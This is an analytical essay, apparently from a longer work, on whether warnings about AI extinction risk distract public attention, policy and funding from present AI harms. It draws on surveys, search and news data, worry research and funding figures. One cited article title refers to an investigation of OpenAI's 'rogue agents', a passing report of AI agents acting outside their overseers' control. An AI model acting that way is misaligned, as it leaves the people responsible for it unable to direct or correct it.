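In 2021, after Acemoglu's article in the *Washington Post*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked why people don't argue this way about other problems. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* he invented parallel cases in which we are told to worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality; about smaller wars already going on, such as the one in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war; about people dying of pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics; and about new variants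 of COVID in poor countries instead of Republican obstruction in Congress.

All of these sound odd, and Alexander explains why with two terms from economics. Two causes are *complements* if effort on one helps the other, and *substitutes* if it displaces effort on the other. Brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because people who hear about one become more willing to believe in the other. Congress and COVID are too unrelated to affect each other much. The distraction argument works only if present and future risks from AI are related closely enough to compete, but not closely enough for effort on one to help with the other. Alexander jokes that they would have to be "the only two substitute goods in the entire intellectual universe".

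The cases about nuclear war and pandemics are the most telling because each compares a huge, uncertain danger with a smaller one that is killing people now. Anyone who makes the distraction argument about AI should either explain why it fails for nuclear war or accept it there too.

An argument can sound odd and still be correct. Alexander suggests that campaigners may have an unspoken agreement not to attack one another's causes, in which case their silence would not show that causes don't compete. People sometimes break the agreement, as Ralph Abernathy did over Apollo. Alexander also recalls an article arguing that funders should spend less on finding cures for disabilities and more on supporting disabled people. He finds this argument easy to understand, because a charity with money set aside for disability has to choose between the two.

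Acemoglu has since offered a broader explanation of why the public fails to acknowledge both AI's real abilities and its possible social damage. According to Fortune (2026), he connects this failure with a political culture that is losing its ability to weigh trade-offs. If he is right, ending talk of extinction would not by itself lead people to discuss job losses sensibly.

### Demons in the police force

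Another explanation is that the two groups are competing for credibility. The best-known voices on AI extinction risk and on present harms are often different people who distrust each other. When a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that those who warned of it were right, and journalists may then trust them on other subjects too. Those who called the danger overblown lose credibility, including on biased software, where they may know far more. By contrast, people who campaign against police brutality usually campaign against faked evidence as well, so an article that proves them right about one issue makes others listen to them about both.

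American drug policy works in a similar way. It sounds natural to say that a war on the cartels distracts from treating addiction, because the supporters of each tend to be political opponents. Such opposition would explain why the distraction argument is common in AI and rare in police reform. This explanation isn't an insult to the critics, since biased software will get less scrutiny if ministers stop consulting the people who study it.

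Critics who think the risk is unreal have a good reply, which is that the police comparison begs the question by assuming that the risk is real. To them, the choice is between addressing police corruption and addressing demonic possession of the police. If newspapers were full of stories about possessed officers and an interviewer asked a police reformer what she was doing about the demons, she would be right to say that they were a distraction from corruption. We don't need to attribute her complaint to envy of the people who work on possession.

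The reformer could instead say she is glad that people are finally questioning the police, and then explain that the trouble is corruption. Reformers often treat eccentric allies this way. When critics of AI safety attack it instead of trying to redirect it, rivalry may be part of the reason. But the reformer would have good grounds for attacking the exorcists if they were blocking real reforms, or if she expected the public to laugh at every police reformer once no demons appeared. Gebru has a similar reason for attacking AI safety, because she believes that talk of extinction serves the companies.

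The demon comparison shows that the distraction argument makes sense only to people who already think the danger is unreal. A person who gives AI a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone sees two real problems, and will want to know why the one involving fewer deaths should get the attention. To persuade that person, the critics need to dispute the probability or show that talk of extinction does harm even if the danger is real.

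### When two worries compete

Whether talk of extinction displaces talk of present harms depends on whether the space they share is fixed. In a ten-minute interview, each minute spent on extinction leaves one less for fraud. A newspaper, however, can print more stories. Suppose it runs four stories a week about AI, three on present harms and one on extinction, and after an alarm it runs nine, four on present harms and five on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 75 to 44 per cent, but the number has risen. A critic and a defender could therefore disagree about whether talk of extinction is a distraction because one looks at the share and the other at the number. If the editor had kept to four stories and given three to extinction, both the share and the number on present harms would have fallen.

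The number of stories probably matters most for a reader who has never heard of biased risk scores, but the ranking matters for a minister who can introduce only one AI bill this year, because only the top issue can get a bill.

Funding for AI safety reduces funding for work on present harms when both come from a budget for AI in general. If a foundation sets aside $10 million for AI and gives $6 million to safety, only $4 million remains for other AI work, including work on biased algorithms. But if the $6 million comes from a donor who would otherwise have given it to pandemic research, work on biased algorithms loses nothing.

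People who speak for two compatible concerns can also compete with each other. A parliamentary committee with one seat for an AI expert must choose between someone who studies discrimination and someone who studies loss of control. The committee could usually add a second seat, but it is less likely to do so if each expert has told it that the other isn't worth hearing.

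## What has been measured about public and political attention

Whether talk of extinction displaces concern about present harms is partly an empirical question. The most direct evidence so far comes from experiments by two political scientists at the University of Zurich.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

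They divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, the third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

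Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. All the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential harm could mean the end of humanity, so people may not use a ten-point scale to compare sizes of harm.

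The table gives the estimated effect of reading about existential risk. The last column, *p*, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some differences by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
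|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
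| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of the estimated effects for immediate harms are also positive, whereas distraction would make them negative, but only one is statistically significant. It comes from Study 1, which asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording might lead people to mix up likelihood and impact. So the experiments give little support to the view that fear of extinction makes people worry more about other harms.

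The result that best fits the distraction argument comes from Study 2, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to check their earlier results, and this one did not hold up. But Study 3 couldn't rule out a small effect. Judging by its unadjusted *p* of 0.45, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points.

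The paper's title therefore overstates the findings, as does its discussion, where Hoes and Gilardi write that reading about existential risk does not reduce concern for immediate harms. At the end of their results, they say more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is a fair description of mixed results. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect, such as people ceasing to care about bias once they hear about extinction, but a small effect could still exist.

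### Concern, attention and money

A more serious limitation is that the experiments don't measure what most critics are worried about. Mollick complained that if the public panicked about extinction, nobody would be able to talk about anything else. A participant who has just read five headlines about extinction can still rate job losses eight out of ten because the survey asks about them, but she may not think about them in the following months, when nobody asks.

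Because the control group read nothing, comparing it with the extinction group also doesn't show what happens when an editor replaces a story about fraud with one about extinction. That newspaper's readers miss the fraud story, even if the extinction story doesn't change their opinion of fraud.

Rating a problem as serious doesn't commit anyone to spending money on it. A voter can think algorithmic bias is extremely serious and still support a government that does nothing about it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to political behaviour, but their article uses only the ratings to test for distraction.

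Hoes was more cautious than the title when the University of Zurich announced the results in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems. A review published the following year, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding as evidence about individuals but treats funding, regulation and the choice of experts to consult as open questions.

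### Grunewald's data from 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence on some of those questions in late 2023, after a spring and summer of warnings about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his work when they argue that policy and public debate have not neglected present harms. Grunewald acknowledged that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He examined five kinds of evidence and considered each weak by itself.

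Grunewald began with policy, pointing to President Biden's executive order and to bipartisan bills that members of Congress had introduced since June on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference. These show that legislators were still thinking about present harms, though introducing a bill takes little effort. He also reported evidence for the other side from the British government's two-day AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they thought existing national and international processes could deal better with bias and misinformation, which is a sensible division of labour if those processes work.

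Grunewald's most ambitious test used Google searches since January 2022. Searches for existential risk and for present harms both rise when AI is in the news, so a simple comparison would be misleading. He assumed that general interest in AI drives both, held it constant, and estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, organisations and people. He measured the effects in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical amount by which searches for a topic vary. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from an average day to one busier than about 62 per cent of days.

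When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, rose by 0.4. Grunewald named copyright as the only harm in which interest might have fallen, but his estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, and its margin of error narrowly excluded zero. For the other ten, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

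As Grunewald himself said, the copyright estimate is not very informative, because most people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI. More seriously, the whole calculation is valid only if nothing else drives both kinds of search. If a Senate hearing covered extinction in the morning and biased hiring software in the afternoon, searches for both would rise together, and the calculation would treat the interest in bias as an effect of the interest in extinction. Grunewald thought such hidden causes were likely, so the estimates are a reason to doubt that interest fell dramatically, but they show little else.

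He also found that leading critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm, with sudden jumps for Bender and Arvind Narayanan. This may be because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings about extinction. If so, the alarm brought the critics an audience, though they presumably spent some of the resulting interviews discussing extinction rather than present harms.

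In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also increased its annual funding for Gebru's institute. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Because foundations take months to decide on grants and longer to change their priorities, Grunewald concluded only that the worst and quickest losses had not happened.

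The comparison with environmentalism was the least conclusive. Defenders of AI safety often remark that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting people from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald suspected that this was because few environmentalists care about present damage but dismiss future damage. He added that perhaps somebody should complain that climate change distracts people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. Exposure has fallen in richer countries, but that could have happened even if climate change had drawn some attention away from air pollution.

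Grunewald came to think that the question of distraction mattered less than the sizes of the risks, because people who agreed on those sizes would mostly stop arguing about distraction. This is probably right about the two camps, but a minister with no view about the probability of catastrophe would still benefit from knowing whether a speech about it will stop her fraud bill from passing.

### What newspapers print

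Later studies have counted news stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries had published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the negative effects each article mentioned, which produced a list of 47,731 from 16,312 articles. Existential risks were the fifth most common of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Risks to society were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights.

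At least in these outlets, extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's harms during the years when critics most often said it did. However, the count doesn't measure how prominent the stories were, and one front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton may reach more people than 20 reports about school software. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The ranking is also old, with environmental harm in last place, whereas by autumn 2026 data centres were among the critics' main examples.

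*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with academic papers and finds that journalists give more weight to tangible harms. Misinformation, for example, ranked only seventh among the risks in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. Any neglect of such harms therefore seems greater among researchers than among journalists.

The tone of coverage became more anxious after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a study that sorted the language of news articles by the kind of situation it described. Descriptions involving danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of the total, and warnings roughly tripled. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant. That vagueness makes it hard to say who gained from the alarm, since one reader may take the phrase to mean robots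 and another fraud.

None of these studies tests for displacement, which would require knowing how many stories about present harms newspapers would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists studied a more general version of the distraction argument long before the dispute over AI. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Weber (2006) called this the *finite pool of worry* and warned climate campaigners that frightening people about global warming might make them less concerned about other risks.

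Weber's main evidence was an experiment by Hansen and colleagues with Argentine farmers. The farmers planned a growing season twice and rated their worries about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second time, they were given a forecast of bad weather. They then worried more about the weather and less about politics, even though the forecast gave them no reason to worry less about politics. Within each round, the farmers who worried most about politics tended to worry least about the weather.

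Researchers could run a much larger test during the coronavirus pandemic, when a frightening new danger spread around the world within a few weeks. If people can only worry about so much at once, they should have become less worried about climate change.

Concern about climate change in Britain mostly held steady during the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents thought climate change just as serious as before, and on the fourth the fall was only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Three months into a strict lockdown, 55 per cent considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33 per cent said the reverse.

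In Norway, worry about climate change fell a little. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues followed 7,998 people from January 2020 to January 2021 for *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (2022), and found that the fall was unrelated to how much people feared infection. Those who feared it more were, if anything, slightly more worried about the climate, perhaps because some people worry more in general. Norway also had a fairly mild pandemic, so fear of the virus may have been too weak to displace much worry about the climate.

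Climate change did, however, become a smaller part of online discussion. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. In the United States, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that climate change's share of the links people posted on Facebook fell by 80 per cent in spring 2020, from 0.25 to 0.05 per cent. The number of climate links also fell, so the smaller share was not only due to an increase in pandemic news. Interest recovered briefly that autumn, when record wildfires burned in the western states.

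Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention to climate change and worry about it in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more concerned about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but worried about it as much as before. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

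Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes how the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it contained less fear and anger. This suggests that people worried less, though different people may have been tweeting about the climate in bad weeks of the pandemic than in good ones. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found that the effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed, and mentions findings that people worry less about the climate during armed conflicts.

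Given this research, both sides of the AI dispute could be right. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, and the total amount people worry seems fairly flexible. Critics such as Mollick were talking about attention, which was clearly limited in 2020.

Still, the pandemic is a poor precedent for the critics' argument that a remote danger from AI distracts people from immediate ones. In 2020 Covid-19, an immediate danger, took attention from climate change, which would do most of its damage later. Based on the pandemic research alone, we would expect data centres and job losses to distract people from extinction. But extinction may well compete better for attention than climate change did, because it is more frightening than a gradual rise in temperature.

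COVID-19 also closed schools and confined people to their homes, which no news story about AI has done, so any displacement of attention within the AI debate is probably much smaller. Extinction and biased software are also both risks from AI, whereas COVID-19 and climate change have little to do with each other, so news about one AI risk could remind people of the other.

### The deficit, the war and the recession

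Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, tested whether issues in the news displace one another. Zhu started from fixed limits. An American network's evening broadcast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Survey respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named at most four or five on average. New channels and magazines could increase the amount of news, but Zhu doubted that they could increase the number of issues people kept in mind.

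He chose the three problems Americans most often named as the country's most important between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He then compared 48 weeks of polls with the number of stories about them on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news.

In Zhu's model, an issue gains public concern when news about it wins over people who were worried about something else, and loses concern when news about other issues wins people away. With only two issues, the change in concern from one week to the next is

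*b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

where *P* is the share of people most concerned about the first issue, *Q* is the share most concerned about the second, and *M* and *N* are the numbers of stories about the first and the second in the previous week. The constants *b* and *c* measure how persuasive the stories are. If extinction were the first issue and job losses the second, the distraction argument would predict that *b* is well above zero, so that every story about extinction takes some people away from job losses.

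The deficit and the war did compete like this. People's attention shifted from the deficit to the war when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, back to the deficit when the federal government shut down in October, and to the war again as American forces gathered in the Gulf. But news about either issue made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters often discussing how the deficit and the war would affect the economy.

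Zhu counted four of the six relationships between issues as supporting the theory. Two of those four, the effects of recession news on concern about the deficit and on concern about the war, were not statistically significant, although he had said beforehand that they should be. If significance is required, only two of the six fit. He also admitted that the three issues made up only about 40 per cent of the public's concerns, and that data about the whole population can't show what happened in any one person's mind.

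Another difficulty with the polls is that respondents had to name the country's most important problem, so one answer could become more popular only if others became less so. Such a survey will show competition between problems even if nobody has stopped caring about any of them. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings have the opposite bias, since a participant can give every risk a ten. The question about the most important problem is closer to the decision a government faces when choosing its main AI bill.

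The recession result is the most useful one for the AI dispute because it shows that whether one concern displaces another depends partly on how reporters present them. Readers may worry more about both extinction and unemployment if a journalist explains that the companies racing to build superintelligence are also replacing their customers' staff. Presenting the two as rival theories of what is wrong with AI encourages readers to choose between them.

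### Narayanan's change of mind

Narayanan, the computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, was one of the better-known critics of talk about extinction. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out and had already said so in talks and on podcasts.

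He distinguished the worry about individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the worry about *advocacy coalitions*, the groups of campaigners, researchers and officials who try to influence policy. Even if the public can worry about two things at once, a coalition concerned with extinction might still win ministers' time and money that would otherwise have gone to a coalition concerned with bias.

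Narayanan thought that this hadn't happened either. He said the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had benefited from each other in many cases since Biden's executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together. A law that makes companies test their models, publish the results and protect whistleblowers could help address worries about both extinction and discrimination.

This concession deserves some weight, because Narayanan had good reason to notice if the safety coalition was pushing his concerns aside. But it is one expert's interpretation, and Gebru interprets much the same events differently. Trump had also revoked the executive order by the time Narayanan cited it, so the two coalitions had lost whatever they had jointly gained from it. The 2023 reply rested mainly on the view that people can reduce present harms now. Someone can hold that view, and so think that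 present harms should come first, without believing that anyone has been distracted.

### What nobody has measured

Legislators' time is probably the most important gap in these measurements. Parliaments publish their timetables, so somebody could count the hours that committees spend on each kind of AI risk and see whether hearings on discrimination become rarer when hearings on catastrophe become more common. Grunewald's count of roundtables at one summit is a very small start. It would be harder to work out what legislators would otherwise have discussed, because a committee that skipped a session on catastrophic risk might have spent the time on an unrelated subject, such as farm subsidies.

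Politicians may also lose interest in a subject once they have done something about it. Weber described a *single action bias*, in which people who are worried about a risk take one step against it and then stop, even if further steps would help. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray, for example, often stop looking for others. If governments behave the same way, a law on catastrophic risk could make a law on biased software less likely, or vice versa, even though voters want both, because ministers would feel that they had already dealt with AI. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

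Autumn 2026 offers a better opportunity to study press attention than any earlier period. Alarm followed almost immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so researchers could compare how many stories newspapers ran on fraud, biased software and job losses in the weeks before and after 8 September. They would have to allow for the growing opposition to data centres, which was also producing news.

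How reading about present harms affects concern about extinction also remains unknown. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks and asked all participants about existential ones, so they have the data to estimate this effect, but their article doesn't report an estimate. If reading about biased software makes people less concerned about extinction, then safety researchers can make the same complaint about distraction that critics make about their work.

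## Whether the supply of researchers and money is fixed

If the supply of researchers and money were fixed, every researcher and dollar that went to AI safety would be unavailable to other causes. The supply of researchers is nearly fixed over a few months, because training a specialist takes years. But over several years, a new subject can attract students and donors who would never have studied or funded an older one.

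### Why new money partly goes into pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to study the effects of higher government spending on research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds very little to extra money. Much of the increase therefore went into higher pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was related to defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what the spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, which crowded out some of their own research.

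Suppose 1,000 safety researchers each cost $200,000 a year, and donors raise the field's budget from $200 million to $300 million. If employers can find only 200 more qualified people in the first year, they may bid the cost up to $250,000 each. The budget has then grown by 50 per cent but the number of researchers by only 20 per cent. If there are 1,500 researchers a few years later, the cost can fall back to $200,000, and the extra money buys 50 per cent more research.

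In the first year the 200 newcomers have to leave other jobs, probably ones that need similar skills. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on Goolsbee's findings, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such pay rise. A rush of money into AI safety should therefore cause more trouble for groups that audit software for bias than for a malaria charity, because those groups also hire machine-learning engineers.

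Goolsbee studied government spending large enough to affect whole professions. AI safety is tiny compared with the profession it recruits from, so a thousand new jobs wouldn't necessarily raise the pay of machine-learning engineers in general. The field may run short of supervisors first, since an experienced researcher can train only a few beginners at a time.

### Counting papers on safety and ethics

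The best data for comparing AI safety with AI ethics come from conference papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at 12 venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI.

They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. So they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442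 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications and agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The two literatures are about the same size, which doesn't suggest that one is taking researchers and money from the other. However, the balance depends on the choice of venues, since two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness supplied 1,349 of the papers. "Safety" is also broader here than in the dispute about extinction. An example of a safety paper in Roytburg and Miller's instructions to the model was a method for making language models produce less harmful content, which addresses a present harm.

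Roytburg and Miller also chart the growth of both literatures, but their 2025 data are incomplete because the proceedings of two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. Even if both literatures grew, safety could still have drawn researchers and money away from ethics, which might otherwise have grown faster.

The papers had 20,690 authors, 78 per cent of whom appeared on only one paper. The two groups seldom write together, but neither has a fixed membership. Many of those who appeared once probably write one paper on safety or ethics and go back to other work, so a count of specialists understates how many researchers can contribute.

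### The size of each field

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. This figure is the total staff of some 115 organisations, taken mostly from their websites. It misses many academics who don't label their work AI safety and a number of Chinese groups, but includes some people who work on other things. A similar but less thorough count in 2022 came to about 400.

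Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The figures come from grant databases, job advertisements and private communications, and exclude what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

| Field | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About 1,100 full-time in 2025 | $566 million in grants in 2025, $1.85 billion expected in 2026 |
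| AI ethics | No headcount; 1,003 authors with at least two papers, against 1,233 for safety | No annual total; ten foundations promised over $200 million in 2023, with no timetable |
| More capable AI | No headcount | $25.2 billion invested in generative AI in 2023; Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by going public in November 2026 |

The 2026 figure for AI safety is probably too high. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has set aside for catastrophic risks of every kind. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published its list of grants by November. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Without Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, the total still rises from about $157 million to about $600 million, although one funder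 that plans to give $100 million in 2026 has no figure for 2025.

The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21 per cent a year, enough to double it in a little under four years. Funding may have tripled in a single year. If funding is growing faster than the number of researchers, some of the extra money will probably go into higher pay, as Goolsbee's findings suggest, though some will also buy computing power.

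More people seem to be waiting to join the field. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new fund with $1 million to give, received 581 applications in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33. A funder who wants more research can pay for the work or for training more people to do it, a choice Romer (2001) discusses in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. BlueDot Impact does some of both. It trains people for AI safety, has made 1,276 grants, nearly all in 2026, and offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity.

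Nobody seems to have a comparable count of the people making AI more capable. Roytburg and Miller's collection has about 15 papers on other subjects for every one on safety or ethics, but many of the others apply AI to particular tasks, and companies don't publish all their research. The gap in money is clearer. Anthropic's share sale raised over 40 times what all 13 safety funders together expect to give in 2026, although the company won't spend it all in one year or spend it only on improving its models.

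### Where the new money comes from

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from the AI industry. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Berger says this would be less than a tenth of all American giving. Anthropic has now gone public.

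Older charities don't lose this money, since it would not exist without the AI boom, but the new donors could still give it to fight malaria instead. The money is also insecure. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, projects $6.84 billion a year for safety in one scenario. Its main result relies entirely on the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, so a fall in AI shares would cut the safety budget even if AI's dangers hadn't changed.

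Coefficient does fund both AI safety and global health from the same budget, so a dollar it spends on one is a dollar it can't spend on the other. But it has increased its giving to both, and is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. It also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy work free of financial interests. It expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, and if the companies do well, that money will also pay for bednets.

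### What moving everyone would add

If all 1,100 safety workers took the friend's advice and went into public health, they would add less than 0.01 per cent to a global health workforce of tens of millions. They might make much more difference in a small specialty, such as research on election security, where a few hundred capable people could change the field.

Americans give about $617 billion a year to charity, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital*, so the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety is only about 0.3 per cent of that. Yet at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill give for bednets, that money would save about 460,000 lives, if the price stayed the same and all of it could be redirected. The critics have a much stronger case about money than about the number of researchers, which suggests that they should give more attention to donors and less to researchers.

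### The Superconducting Super Collider

Whether money moves when a project ends depends on who controls the money. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that American physicists began building in Texas, was planned as a ring 54 miles around. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion when President Reagan endorsed it in 1987 to about $11 billion by 1993.

Some of the collider's fiercest opponents were scientists who wanted the money for other research. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) traces the complaint to 1961, when the physicist Alvin Weinberg compared large accelerators to the pyramids and said they diverted talent from human well-being. Officials promised that the collider would not take money from other research, but Mervis's *More for SSC* reported at the time that many analysts didn't believe them.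 Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016) calls the promise of new money "a convenient fiction", because the collider had to compete for funding in Congress every year, especially with energy and water projects.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in October 1993, after the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million. The Clinton administration had asked for $640 million to continue construction for another year. Congress approved the same sum, but "to be used only to orderly terminate" the project, as reprinted in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). The money paid for severance, ending contracts and restoring the site. The cancellation therefore freed no money in the first year. In its *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request*, the Department of Energy asked for another $180 million to complete the termination.

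Very little went to particle physics afterwards. The field had $617.5 million in 1994, and a House committee proposed $646.9 million for 1995, according to AIP's *DOE FY1995 Budget Bill Goes To House Floor* (1994). Senators proposed $631.5 million, according to AIP's *DOE FY 1995 Budget Bill Goes to Senate Floor* (1994). They had added about $10 million to the administration's request, partly because they feared that losing the collider, on top of other cuts, would cripple the field.

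The physicist Steven Weinberg, who had lobbied for the collider, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2012 that none of the money saved had gone to other areas of science. The senators' $10 million is a small exception at most. The savings may still have helped other programmes, because Congress had capped its total annual spending and cancelling the collider left more room under the cap, but nobody can say which programmes gained.

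Congress did move money from another project it cancelled that autumn, NASA's Advanced Solid Rocket Motor. The National Science Foundation received $22 million of the savings, according to Physics Today's *Congress Cancels SSC and Allocates High Budgets for Technology in 1994* (1993). The same Senate subcommittee handled both agencies' budgets, which probably made the transfer easier.

The collider's staff of about 2,000, including some 200 physicists, also had to find other work. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider Discussed*, the collider's director, Roy Schwitters, said that many of the young physicists took their mathematical skills into financial services. Opponents who had wanted that talent to go to other sciences could not direct it there.

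Private donors can usually change their plans more easily than Congress, but some private funding for AI safety is as hard to redirect as government funding. The chip maker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. That computing power would not help a food bank. Astralis, a foundation that pools donations for AI safety, would presumably have to ask its donors before spending their money on poverty. Coefficient already divides its budget between catastrophic risks and global health, so a critic who wants money redirected would do best to start there.

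### Research done by AI systems

The limited supply of researchers may matter less because AI systems now do a growing share of research. If safety researchers get as much help from AI as METR thinks Anthropic's developers do, the field can do more without recruiting anyone from another cause.

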